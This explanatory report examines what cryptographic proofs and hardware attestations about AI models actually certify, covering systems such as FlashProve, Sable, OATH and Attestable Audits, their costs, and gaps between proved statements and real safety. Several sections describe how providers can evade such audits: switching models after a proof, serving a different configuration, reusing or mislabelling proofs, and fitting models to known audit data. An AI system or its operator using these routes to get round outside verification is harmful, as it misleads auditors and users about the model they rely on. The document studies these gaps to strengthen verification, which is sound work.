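# The specification gap in verifiable AI claims

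## What a cryptographic proof about an AI model establishes

A verifiable claim about an AI model comes with evidence that outsiders can check without trusting the company making the claim. The evidence is usually either a cryptographic proof, which is data that can be checked mathematically, or an attestation, which is a signed record from secure hardware. Outsiders need such evidence because companies keep secret the weights of their commercial models (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model outputs). Someone who reads that a closed model passed 98% of a safety test usually has only the company's word for it. A 2020 report on verifiable claims urged AI developers to make statements that others could check, but until recently proofs were far too slow for any model that people use. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents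 FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it.

A cryptographic proof about an AI model establishes one exact statement. That statement is narrower than what most people want to know, which is whether the model is safe to use. The specification gap is the difference between the two.

### Statements, witnesses and relations

The provider, which cryptographers call the prover, is the company or laboratory that makes the claim and produces the proof. The auditor, which they call the verifier, is whoever checks the proof and relies on it. The statement is the public sentence that the proof certifies, and the witness is the private data that make it true. A relation is a set of pairs (x, w), where x is a statement and w is a witness. A statement x is true if the relation contains (x, w) for some w.

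*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a toy program that adds two private numbers and publishes the sum. If the inputs are 2 and 3, the program outputs 5, and a proof can convince anyone that it ran and gave that result without revealing whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. The inputs could also have been 6 and 4,294,967,295, because the program adds 32-bit integers, which wrap round to zero after that last value. The proof therefore establishes only that the inputs sum to 5 in 32-bit arithmetic, which an auditor could mistake for ordinary addition.

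A zero-knowledge proof system must meet three conditions. Completeness means that an honest provider with a valid witness can convince the auditor. Soundness means that the auditor accepts a false statement only with negligible probability, whatever the provider tries. Solberg calculates in *Sable* (2026) that this probability is 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹, for one recent prover of language-model outputs. Zero knowledge means that the auditor learns nothing about the witness except that it makes the statement true.

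Claims about AI models need one more tool, the commitment. This is a short value, often a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint of a file), that the provider publishes and that fixes the hidden weights, so that the provider cannot swap them later. With it, a benchmark claim becomes the relation

R = { ((c, S, s), w) : Commit(w) = c and Score(w, S) = s }

or, in words: there are weights w that match commitment c and score s on audit set S. The audit set is the list of test inputs. The score is an average,

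Score(w, S) = (1/|S|) · Σ g(x, f(x; w)), summed over all x in S,

where f(x; w) is the model's output on input x and the grader g gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The model's architecture f and the grader g belong to the relation too, and an auditor who has not read them does not know what the proof certifies.

Both conditions inside R matter. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, tested a reworked public release of zkLLM, a prover for language models, and found that its code did not bind the values of the weights to the proved claim, so a run with altered weights still passed the check. A proof from this code could therefore look valid without establishing which model had been run.

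A commitment is far shorter than the weights, so in principle an enormous number of weight files match the same c. Proving only that "there are weights" that match c and score well would therefore mean little. Provers for AI are designed to have a stronger property, knowledge soundness, which means that a provider that convinces the auditor must hold a suitable witness. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) requires it for this reason. Since nobody can feasibly find two weight files that match one commitment, the weights the provider holds are the ones it committed to.

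How can a short check settle a computation with trillions of steps? As Xia and colleagues explain, the provider first rewrites the computation as equations over a finite field, for example the integers modulo a large prime. Matrix multiplications, the bulk of a neural network's work, become multiply-and-add equations. Functions that are awkward in whole numbers become look-ups in a table that the parties fix beforehand. The auditor then tests all the equations together at random points. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, gives a compact case. To show that Y = XW, where X has a rows and n columns and W has n rows and b columns, the provider packs every entry into a polynomial in one variable z:

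Σᵢⱼ zⁱᵇ⁺ʲ Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ (Σᵢ zⁱᵇ Xᵢₖ) (Σⱼ zʲ Wₖⱼ)

If the product is right, the two sides agree for every z. If even one entry of Y is wrong, the sides are different polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If z is drawn at random from a field much larger than ab, the two sides will therefore almost certainly differ. The number of equations drops from the order of anb to the order of an + nb. In practice, the random values come from a hash of the provider's earlier messages, so the provider cannot choose them and the auditor does not need to be online.

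The wrap-around seen in the toy program is also a risk at this scale. An equation may hold modulo the prime but fail for ordinary integers, so a provider could change the computation and still pass the check. To prevent this, Solberg adds bounds that keep both sides of every equation below the prime.

### Attestation from secure hardware

The other route leaves the computation as it is and relies on the hardware. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip hashes the code it has loaded (the hash is called a measurement) and signs a record with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the measurement matches that of code an auditor has examined, the auditor has evidence that this code ran on these inputs and produced this result.

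Large companies already run systems on this principle. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, cites Google's Private AI Compute, where a server receives its working credentials only after its attestation matches reference values. The post also summarises the design behind Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which Anthropic called an early sketch. In that design, a security chip measures every stage of a server's start-up, and a key server releases keys only if the measurements match. The Attestable Audits prototype runs whole benchmarks inside an enclave.

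An enclave is attractive because the model runs at close to its normal speed, but the auditor has to trust the chip vendor. According to Song, that means trusting the vendor's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through such things as timing or power use. According to noze, NVIDIA's description of confidential computing on its H100 processor puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. That exclusion is reasonable when the enclave protects a customer from a stranger, but more worrying when the provider is under suspicion, because the provider may have the hardware in its own building. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which covers attestation, rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use. It found a commercial technical basis for fifteen of them, but rated none adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model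 itself.

A cryptographic proof does not require trust in a chip, but it still requires some trust. Some systems depend on public random parameters that a group generates in a ceremony, and these are safe only if at least one participant destroyed the secret behind its contribution. Users must also trust that the software correctly implements the protocol. Anthropic's team proved the completeness, soundness and zero knowledge of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. But according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, and people have to compare them by hand.

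An attestation, like a proof, still gives the auditor a precise statement about code, inputs and a result.

### The first general system for proved evaluations

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) describe *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* as the first end-to-end demonstration of proved evaluations for arbitrary machine-learning models. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that requires no exchange of messages. The model provider first converts a trained model to ONNX, an open file format, and compiles it into a circuit, the full list of equations for the model's computation. This produces a large proving key for the provider and a small verification key for the auditor. The provider then runs the model normally on a dataset it chooses, proves for each item that weights with a given hash turn that input into that output, and publishes the collected proofs.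 After release, a user who doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that weights with the same hash produce it.

The provider also has to decide how much to reveal. It can publish all the outputs, which lets anyone compute other statistics from them, or it can wrap the proofs in a further proof that discloses only the final score. The further proof protects the outputs from copying but hides the pattern of errors. South and colleagues mention face recognition, where good overall accuracy can conceal much worse results for faces that are not white and male. If the provider discloses only the score, the auditor also has to inspect the code that computes it.

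The models were tiny. A linear regression with about 30 parameters took 0.1 seconds to prove, a small image classifier with 19,800 parameters took 3.1 seconds, and the decoder of an image generator with just over a million parameters took 142 seconds. A nanoGPT-type language model took 2,781 seconds despite having only 250,000 parameters, because proving time depends on the number of operations rather than the number of parameters. Its proving key filled 219 gigabytes. In this scheme, language models need a separate proof for each token (a word or piece of a word), so proving a thousand one-token answers from that model one after another would take about 32 days. Checking each proof took under three seconds for all the models.

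South and colleagues acknowledge the other limit, that a proved evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". This limit comes from the choice of test, so faster provers do not reduce it.

### What providers can prove in late 2026, and at what cost

Xia and colleagues sort cryptographic proofs about AI models into three classes. Proofs of inference certify that a committed model produced an output from an input. Proofs of training certify that each update to the weights followed the declared procedure on committed data. Proofs in the third class certify some property of training without checking all the arithmetic. The figures in the table below for zkLLM, Attestable, VeriLoRA, VFT, VeriDP and zkLLMPoT come from their survey. Hardware, precision and security levels differ between rows, so the table shows orders of magnitude and does not rank the systems.

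| Class | System | Model size (parameters) | Reported proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 s for 2,048 tokens, one A100 processor |
| Inference | Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens, one RTX PRO 6000 |
| Inference | Attestable | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second, one H100 |
| Inference | FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | about 110 tokens per second, one H100 |
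| Training (fine-tuning) | VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 s per step, one A100 |
| Training (fine-tuning) | VFT | not reported | 17 to 31 s per step, two to four processors |
| Property of training | VeriDP | up to 11.2 million | 0.34 to 8.5 s per training sample, one CPU core |
| Property of training | zkLLMPoT | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 s per 512-token audit, one A100 |

Proofs of inference have improved fastest. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) relays Anthropic's comparison of FlashProve with an earlier system, VerInf. VerInf needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens from a 400-billion-parameter model; at FlashProve's rate, the same number of tokens from that model takes about nine seconds. A FlashProve proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 to 21 seconds. The provider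 also needs about 39 minutes to produce a commitment, which then serves some 16 million requests. The overhead is still heavy, at roughly 72 to 94 times the processor time of normal serving, according to Help Net Security. For Sable it is 41 to 50 times, or 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

These prices are for proofs of different statements, and "verified inference" could mean any of them if the statement isn't specified. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, the one the model ranks highest after the given text. Sable covers a whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the reply stops, but it is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model. Attestable describes its self-reported figures as alpha results, and noze notes that outsiders could not rerun them as of August. Song's FlashProve-Next,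 an independent project despite its name, checks a random sample of the computation in the number format the server uses. Its statement includes a public threshold for how much of the work, weighted by cost, may fall outside rounding tolerance. The default is one half, so the guarantee does not cover deviations that affect a smaller share of the work. Lowering the threshold to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the proving cost about 6.6-fold.

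Training remains much harder to prove. VeriLoRA handles low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on while the large base model stays fixed, and proving one training step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. When Xia and colleagues ran the system themselves on a 7-billion-parameter model with 2,048-token inputs, proving a step took 11,100 times as long. At 249 seconds a step, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 29 days. None of the systems in their survey proves the full initial training of a large language model.

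Proofs about properties of training avoid some of this computation by certifying less. VeriDP shows, only for small networks, that each training step limited the influence of single examples and added the declared random noise, which is a privacy guarantee. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies that a committed model reaches a claimed objective value on inputs that the auditor picks, and the computation required does not depend on how long training lasted. Its timings are sums of separate benchmarks on synthetic data, so they are closer to an estimate than to a measured run. The proof has the same form as the benchmark relation R, with the objective in place of the score, so it establishes how the finished weights perform but not how they were produced.

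### A chatbot proved safe on 98% of test prompts

Suppose a provider publishes a proof that its chatbot answered 98% of 1,000 test prompts safely. In the notation above, S holds the 1,000 prompts, s is 0.98, and g gives 1 when the grader judges an answer safe. The proof establishes that the provider holds weights matching c and that 980 of the 1,000 answers passed.

Such a proof is now affordable, at least for an open model. At Sable's speed, proving a thousand exchanges of 4,096 tokens each would take about 26 hours on one processor and cost about 64 dollars, not counting the proof of the grader's own computation. But even if the proof is flawless and all 980 answers passed, an auditor has to accept four further premises to conclude that "this chatbot is safe".

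1. The proof concerns the system in use. The commitment fixes one set of weights, whereas users meet a running service. The write-up of a technical meeting, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), points out that evaluation results may no longer be valid once a provider modifies the model. Even an honest provider may prove one version and serve another, because FlashProve works on a version of its model in integer arithmetic. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that of 192 replies from ordinary serving, none matched that version's top choice at every token.

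2. The test set represents future inputs. The proof covers 1,000 particular prompts. The chatbot will meet its deployment distribution, the inputs of real use with their real frequencies, and the relation R does not mention it.

3. The score measures the property it is named after. What the proof certifies is the grader's verdict, and "safe" is the name someone gave to it. The verdict is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a property that is hard to measure.

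4. The provider did not obtain the score by gaming. South and colleagues concede that a provider could fit a model to the benchmark and then faithfully serve that very model. It would pass every check and could still be a bad model.

A proof's specification gap is the part of these links that the proved statement doesn't cover. The soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ applies only to that statement, and an auditor's confidence that "this chatbot is safe" can't exceed their confidence in the weakest link. If a link fails, the proof remains valid but is no longer evidence that the chatbot is safe, although it may still be.

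The size of the gap depends on both the claim and the proof. There is no gap if the provider claims only that "our committed model passed 980 of these 1,000 prompts under this grader." Proving a better statement can also narrow the gap. If the provider proves that each reply it serves came from weights matching c, the auditor can check much of the first premise. Other premises can't be checked this way. For example, no equation over the weights can establish that the grader's standard for a safe answer is correct.

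## Whether the proof concerns the system people use

A provider can prove a score for one model and then serve its users a different one. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) calls this model switching. A benchmark proof does not prevent it, because the relation R does not constrain which weights the provider uses to answer later requests.

Sellers can save money by switching to a smaller model, and some appear to do so already. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) covers "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One of them charged the official price for OpenAI's GPT-5, but its answers had the statistical fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open model.

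Outsiders can catch some switches from the text alone. *KBF* (2026) tests models with questions near the edge of their knowledge. The test caught all 155 substitutions tried across 16 commercial endpoints and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. But the auditor takes the reference answers from the developer's official service, so the test can expose a dishonest reseller but not a developer that switches models behind its own service. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for providers that replace only a fraction of answers. This test needs no official service, but the auditor has to run the claimed model locally, which rules out closed models. With 200 requests and a tenth of the answers replaced, it flagged the provider at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never flagged the provider, and replacing a quarter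 of the answers raised the detection rate only to 7%.

### A proof for each answer

A stronger remedy is to attach a proof to each answer, for the relation

R_answer = { ((c, x, y), w) : Commit(w) = c and f(x; w) = y }

where x is the user's prompt and y is the answer. If c is the same value as in the benchmark proof, the weights that earned the score also produced the answer. When Franzese and colleagues wrote, such proofs were far too slow for a live service. One system, FairProof, needed about four minutes per answer for a network with 130 parameters, and another, Mystique, needed about nine minutes for an ordinary image classifier. FlashProve is much faster, but its overhead is still heavy.

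OATH avoids most of this cost by proving only a random sample of answers, after the fact. It deals with fairness in yes-or-no decisions such as loans, where the approval rates of two groups, a and b, may differ by no more than a public threshold θ:

|Pr(approve | a) − Pr(approve | b)| ≤ θ

The lender first commits to its model and proves that the gap stays within θ on a calibration dataset. It then serves customers without proofs. A customer sends a signed application, the two sides jointly generate any random numbers the model needs, and the lender returns a signed decision. The customer then files a hash of the application, the random numbers and the decision with the auditor. The whole exchange takes about a quarter of a second.

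Later, the auditor draws a random sample of ν decisions from each group. The lender proves in zero knowledge that its committed model made each decision and that each matches the hash the customer filed. Because customers filed the hashes before the auditor drew the sample, the lender can't alter its records afterwards. The lender also has to prove the gap over all the applications it received, which exposes an unrepresentative calibration dataset.

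If cheating changes the measured gap by ε, the audit catches the lender with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν, where ν is the number of decisions checked from each group. Franzese and colleagues check 7,600 decisions, 3,800 from each group. The audit then misses a shift of one percentage point with probability at most 5.34 × 10⁻⁹, and a shift of a quarter of a point with probability at most 0.9%. For a simple logistic regression, this audit takes about 83 minutes on a laptop.

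The sample protects the group statistic much better than it protects any one customer. If the lender switched models for one decision in 10,000, spread evenly over the groups, the audit would miss every switched decision about 47% of the time. The guarantee also depends on the lender not colluding with customers or inventing fake ones. Still, sampling would greatly reduce the computation needed for language model proofs. At FlashProve's overhead, proving a random 1% of answers would less than double a provider's processor time.

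### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use secure hardware to tie each answer to an audit. Their protocol has three stages. Each stage runs in a fresh enclave that first publishes a signed measurement of its software and a new public key.

1. In an optional preparation stage, the provider uploads its encrypted model M. The enclave compresses M into a smaller model M_q by storing the weights with fewer bits (quantisation). It hashes both models and signs the pair of hashes.
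2. In the audit, the provider uploads M_q, and the auditor uploads the test code and test data. Both encrypt their files, so neither sees the other's. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score R in a public log, with a signed record that links R to the hashes of M_q and the test package.
3. When the model goes into use, the enclave fetches those records and loads the model only if its hash matches. The user sends an encrypted prompt and receives a reply with a signed record of the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and R.

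The user can check that the hardware vendor's key signed the record, that the measurement matches published software, that the model's hash is in the log, and that the record contains the user's prompt and the reply they received. The user can't see the test data, which stay secret so that providers can't cheat.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the toxicity column gives the share of replies that an automatic classifier labeled toxic.

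| Set-up | Weights | MMLU | Toxic replies | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 4-bit | 51.4% | 2.4% | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 4-bit | 52.6% | 2.0% | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 4-bit | 48.6% | 1.7% | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, L40S graphics processor | 16-bit | 58.9% | 2.6% | 202 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues report a cost 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but that ratio matches the second row. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. Most of the extra cost comes from running on ordinary processors, and they expect an enclave on a suitable graphics processor to reduce the overhead to about five times.

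### When a compressed model takes the test

The enclave had too little memory for the full model, M, so the test used the compressed model, M_q. The protocol still allows the provider to serve M with M_q's score. The signed pair of hashes shows that a known program made M_q from M, but not that the two models behave alike.

In the prototype, the compressed and full models behaved somewhat differently. MMLU accuracy was 51.4% for the compressed model and 58.9% for the full one. Some of that gap may be noise, since the three 4-bit runs differ from one another by up to four points. Some of it is due to formatting, since the compressed model got 57.4% right among the answers that the test code could parse. The two models gave almost the same number of toxic replies, 12 and 13 out of 500, but not necessarily to the same prompts.

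A score that is too low does little harm on a test of general knowledge, but it is a problem on a test of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, because the certificate would then understate what the served model can do. The simplest fix is to serve M_q, which the protocol also allows. Otherwise the provider could audit M on larger secure hardware, or run both models on the audit set and have the enclave sign how often their answers agree.

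### Fixed-point proofs of floating-point models

Many cryptographic proofs also certify a substitute for the model people use, because they use different arithmetic from the chips that serve it. Chips usually run neural networks in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 16-bit floating point, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so adding 1 twice gives 2,048, whereas adding 1 + 1 first gives 2,050. A chip splits long sums among many parallel units, and how it splits them can change with the load on the server.

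Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a prime, where a sum is the same in any order. Their designers therefore often convert the model to fixed point, in which each value is a whole number with an agreed scale. At a scale of 256, for example, 0.7312 becomes 187, which stands for about 0.7305. A proof can reproduce floating-point rounding, but each operation then needs many more equations. Proofs of training have the same difficulty. Franzese and colleagues use floating point for their own small models. Mystique, which they use to estimate the resources needed for larger networks, converts between number formats and loses a little accuracy.

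For an average over many cases, the difference can be negligible. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) proved statistics about a credit model on 32,768 real US mortgage applications. The proved calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies, was within 0.00037 of an ordinary calculation on the same rows. The range of the numbers was a bigger problem, because a single sum over the data overflowed past a few thousand rows. The team therefore split the applications into 32 batches and proved each one separately.

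Rounding differences matter more in text generation. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a small difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. The differently worded reply may be just as safe, but the auditor has no proof about the reply the user saw. A provider can remove the mismatch by serving the fixed-point version. It can instead prove the computation in the server's own number format and accept a stated rounding tolerance, as in Song's FlashProve-Next.

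### What a hash of the weights leaves out

Even when the weights match bit for bit, they are only part of the service. The provider usually puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. Schnabl and colleagues ran their toxicity test with a short system prompt that told the model to be a helpful assistant, but a commercial service may use a different one. According to *AgentProv* (2026), a different system prompt can make a text-based test falsely indicate that an honest provider has swapped the model. A safety score under one system prompt is therefore weak evidence of how safe the model is under another.

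Sampling settings matter too. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Schnabl and colleagues set it between 0.1 and 0.3, which favours the most likely replies. A service that runs at a higher temperature will produce unusual replies more often, including any harmful ones the test was likely to miss. *API-TAIL* lists temperature, cut-offs for unlikely tokens, repetition penalties, default system prompts and numerical precision among the settings that honest providers vary under one model name, usually without documenting them. Its team had earlier found that one developer's own service applied a penalty of about 1.5 to tokens that had already appeared.

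Many services also have filters, which are separate programs that block some prompts or replies. A provider could pass an audit with the filters on and later switch them off without changing the hash of the weights. Tools such as web search are harder to specify, because a provider can commit to the tool's code but not to the pages it will find later. An update to the weights changes the hash, but users will notice only if they receive a proof or attestation with their answers.

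A fuller relation for a served answer would be

R_served = { ((c, h, σ, r, x, y), (w, k)) : Commit(w) = c, Hash(k) = h and y = Serve(w, k, σ, r, x) }

Here k is the private configuration (system prompt, filters and tool definitions), σ holds the sampling settings, r holds the random numbers, and Serve is the whole program that turns a prompt into a reply. The benchmark proof has to use the same c, h and σ; otherwise the score is for a different system. Enclaves make this easier because the measurement can cover all the software in the enclave without extra equations, but someone still has to read that software to find out which settings it contains.

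### Valid proofs with the wrong label

A provider can also attach a valid proof to the wrong claim. In *Proof Validity Is Not Statement Validity*, Espejel gives the example of a model that inspects photographs of aircraft engine blades. If a sound proof is separate from its accompanying record, someone could file a proof about a test photograph under a real aircraft, or claim that a result used the approved threshold when it used a demonstration threshold.

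Espejel tried seven such changes on a proof in the style of EZKL, an open-source tool for proving neural networks. They affected the model's name, the input, the output, the numerical settings, the hash of the model file, the context in which the auditor accepts the proof, and the proof's own public values. Checking the proof alone caught only the change to its public values. Checking it together with a statement that contained all seven fields caught every change, but that is close to true by definition. The first result is more informative because it shows how much an application can leave unchecked even when the proof tool works correctly. Espejel does not regard this as a flaw in EZKL.

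The pseudocode in *Attestable Audits* contains a similar slip. The text describes a signature that ties the model and the test to the score, but the signature in the audit-stage listing covers only the hashes of the model and the test package. Code that followed the listing exactly would leave the score unsigned.

Putting labels inside the statement prevents them from being changed later, but it doesn't make them true. If a provider enters an approved model's name beside the commitment to a different model, the record will still be consistent. The auditor therefore needs an independent source, such as a public log, to check which commitment belongs to which model and which policy was in force.

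The proof's date also needs checking, because an old proof never stops being valid. Uddin and colleagues propose that a bank examiner issue a nonce, a random value used only once, and require the proof to include it so that the bank cannot resubmit last year's result. Their tests used a fixed, published nonce, and they have not yet built the version that draws it from a public source of randomness. They did test two retrained versions of the model and confirmed that a proof is tied to the version it was made for.

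### Errors outside the verified code

All these repairs depend on software that checks the right statement. Google's Quantum AI group published a proof that it had a quantum circuit for a key step in breaking a common form of encryption, together with limits on the circuit's size. Trail of Bits then produced a proof that a circuit used no Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive quantum operation. Google's original checking software accepted the proof, but the circuit actually used 5,980,691. The cryptography had worked, but the program that counted the gates had bugs. Google has fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims stand.

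The proof system itself can also be faulty. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes six systems that did not always include the whole public claim in the hash that generates the random checks, so they could accept false claims. Developers have since fixed each one with one or two lines of code. Ordinary tests often miss such faults because they run an honest prover.

Machine-checked proofs about software can rule out many bugs, but only in the code they cover. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) presents thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped formal verification in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs, from the company Cryspen, which the paper calls CE Labs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) describes others. In one,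 the same starting value gave different keys on different machines. In another, verified code correctly reported an error, but the unverified code around it discarded the error and crashed.

The remaining four were in the verified specification and proof code, and Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) explains three of them. One specification used the wrong rounding constant, so in one setting it turned 0 into 104, while the program that people ran had the right constant. A proof that the two matched would have failed, but the build was set to accept that part without checking it. Elsewhere, a proof relied on the false claim that 12-bit numbers fit into one bit, and the project's documentation listed the file containing that proof as fully verified.

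Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which is in a public dispute with Cryspen. On the day Symbolic Software published these three bugs, Cryspen's chief research scientist wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. The two sides agree more about where bugs usually turn up. HACL*, an older library that Bhargavan worked on, has 245,000 lines of verified source code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Over nine years, most of the bugs users found were in the connecting code, and the team twice found errors in the specifications.

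The thirteen vulnerabilities don't give a failure rate, because Kobeissi went looking for them and did not adjust the count for the amount of code. These libraries are not AI provers, but AI provers such as FlashProve also have a boundary between proved and unproved parts, and translating the code automatically would not remove it. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) examined the tool that translates Cryspen's code into a form suitable for proof, and built five programs that passed their tests and were translated without warnings but still contained security gaps.

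*Verification Theatre* reports the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects differed in how well they documented what the proofs covered and whether they reran the proofs automatically. An auditor can ask the provider of an AI proof for this documentation and for automatic reruns.

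## From one test set to future inputs

A proof that a provider's chatbot passed 980 of 1,000 prompts covers only those prompts, even if the provider serves exactly the model it committed to. Whether users can expect a similar pass rate on their own prompts depends on where the 1,000 came from and whether the provider saw them before it committed to the model.

### What soundness leaves out

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, distinguish between what an audit certifies and what the auditor wants to know. The certified predicate f is a yes-or-no test of the weights w on one audit set S. (It is unrelated to f(x; w), the model's output.) In an accuracy audit that allows an error rate of t,

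f(w, S) = 1 exactly when err_S(w) ≤ t

where err_S(w) is the share of items in S that the model gets wrong. The intended property F concerns D, the probability distribution that the items in S come from:

F(w) = 1 exactly when err_D(w) ≤ t

where err_D(w) is the chance that the model gets a new item from D wrong.

Soundness covers f but not F, because the public statement is about one audit set, S. If the model did well on S, the statement is true even if the model does badly on other inputs from D.

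Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurance company that uses a model to approve or deny claims and saves money with every denial. An auditor asks the company to prove that the model is at least 95% accurate on a set of past claims. If the company already has those claims, it can produce a model that decides them correctly and denies nearly all others, and the proof would still be valid.

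### Certified at 99%, below 30% on new data

To measure how much f and F can differ, Luck and colleagues acted as a dishonest provider on six public datasets on topics such as employment, credit and crime. Each audit set had 1,000 records, or 500 for the smallest dataset, and they held out 30% of the data to represent future cases. Most of their models were decision trees, which sort cases by a series of threshold questions. One model passed an audit with over 99% accuracy but got less than 30% of new cases from the same distribution right, when tossing a coin would have got about half right. In fairness audits on three of the datasets, the difference between two groups' approval rates was close to zero on the audit set and close to its maximum of 100 percentage points on other data.

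The provider in these experiments got the result it wanted by choosing the training data, without tampering with the proof or the training procedure. A further proof that training followed the declared procedure would therefore not have exposed the provider.

An auditor could try to catch such a provider by testing whether its training data and the audit data come from the same distribution. Luck and colleagues tried two standard tests, Welch's t-test, which compares averages, and Levene's test, which compares spreads. At a 5% significance level, the tests should wrongly flag about 5% of honest datasets. They flagged none of the manipulated ones, which resembled the audit data more closely than honest data did. An auditor could treat an unusually close match as a warning, but a provider could loosen the match. The team also proved that a broad class of tests can't detect the manipulation,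 namely those that depend on the overall shape of the data and whose results no single record can shift by much. Some other test might still work, though they think this is unlikely.

The evidence is weaker for models other than decision trees. Ensembles of trees could also be made to pass audits dishonestly, but Luck and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee only for single trees. Over ten runs, a neural network trained on US employment data averaged 88.8% accuracy on the audit set and 69.8% on held-out data, a much smaller difference.

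With language models, a provider can get a similar effect by training on a public test set. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports doing this with small versions of BART, a language model from 2019. One scored 92.0% on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far more capable model, had the best score on the public leaderboard used for comparison, at 80.9%. A cryptographic proof that the BART model scored 92.0% would still have been sound.

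### Six of nine published schemes

In all these cases the provider knew at least some of the audit data before it committed to its model. Some of the audits failed even when the provider had seen only a small fraction of the records. Luck and colleagues therefore examined when each of nine published schemes for private audits reveals the audit data. Six were at least partly vulnerable. Three of these were vulnerable as designed. The other three did not specify the order of events, but their designers suggested using public datasets, which a provider can study in advance.

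Three schemes resisted the attack. In one, the client commits to a test set, the provider commits to a model, and both put down a deposit before the client reveals the test set. OATH can fall back on the cases that real customers submit, and FairProof issues a separate certificate for each customer, so neither depends on a reference dataset.

Luck and colleagues chose the nine as examples of the field, so the count doesn't show how common the problem is. They also stress that the cryptography in these schemes works as described. Papernot, one of the team, co-wrote two of the vulnerable schemes. Some designers exclude the problem by assumption. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), for example, presents a scheme that requires authenticated data and explicitly leaves out providers that can forge their dataset. An auditor who relies on such a certificate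 has to find out who authenticated the data.

### Commit, sample, prove

The repair that Luck and colleagues propose changes the order of events:

1. The provider commits to its weights.
2. The auditor draws n items independently from D and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed weights pass f on these items.

The provider can't have fitted the weights to the sample, because it fixed them before the auditor drew it. That makes an old statistical result, Hoeffding's inequality, applicable. For n independent items, the chance that the error rate in the sample differs from the true error rate by δ or more is at most

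2·exp(−2nδ²)

An unlucky sample can make a model look better or worse than it is, so the audit needs two margins. The auditor passes any model with a sample error of up to t + δ, which protects an honest provider whose model has a true error rate of at most t. A model that passes may then have a true error rate of up to t + 2δ. The formula limits both the risk that a good model fails and the risk that a model with a true error rate above t + 2δ passes.

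With 10,000 items and δ = 0.02, the exponent is −8 and the formula gives 0.00067, or about 1 in 1,500. But if the auditor wants an error rate of at most 1%, the model passes with up to 3% errors in the sample, and the certificate guarantees only that its true error rate is at most 5%. To halve δ at the same risk, the auditor needs four times as many items. The table below keeps the risk at 0.00067 and the threshold at 1%. Its last column uses Sable's price of 6.4 cents per request, again excluding the proof of the grader.

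| Items (n) | Margin (δ) | Highest sample error that passes | Guaranteed error rate | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 3% | 5% | $640 |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 2% | 3% | $2,560 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 1.2% | 1.4% | $64,000 |
| 16,000,000 | 0.0005 | 1.05% | 1.1% | $1.02 million |

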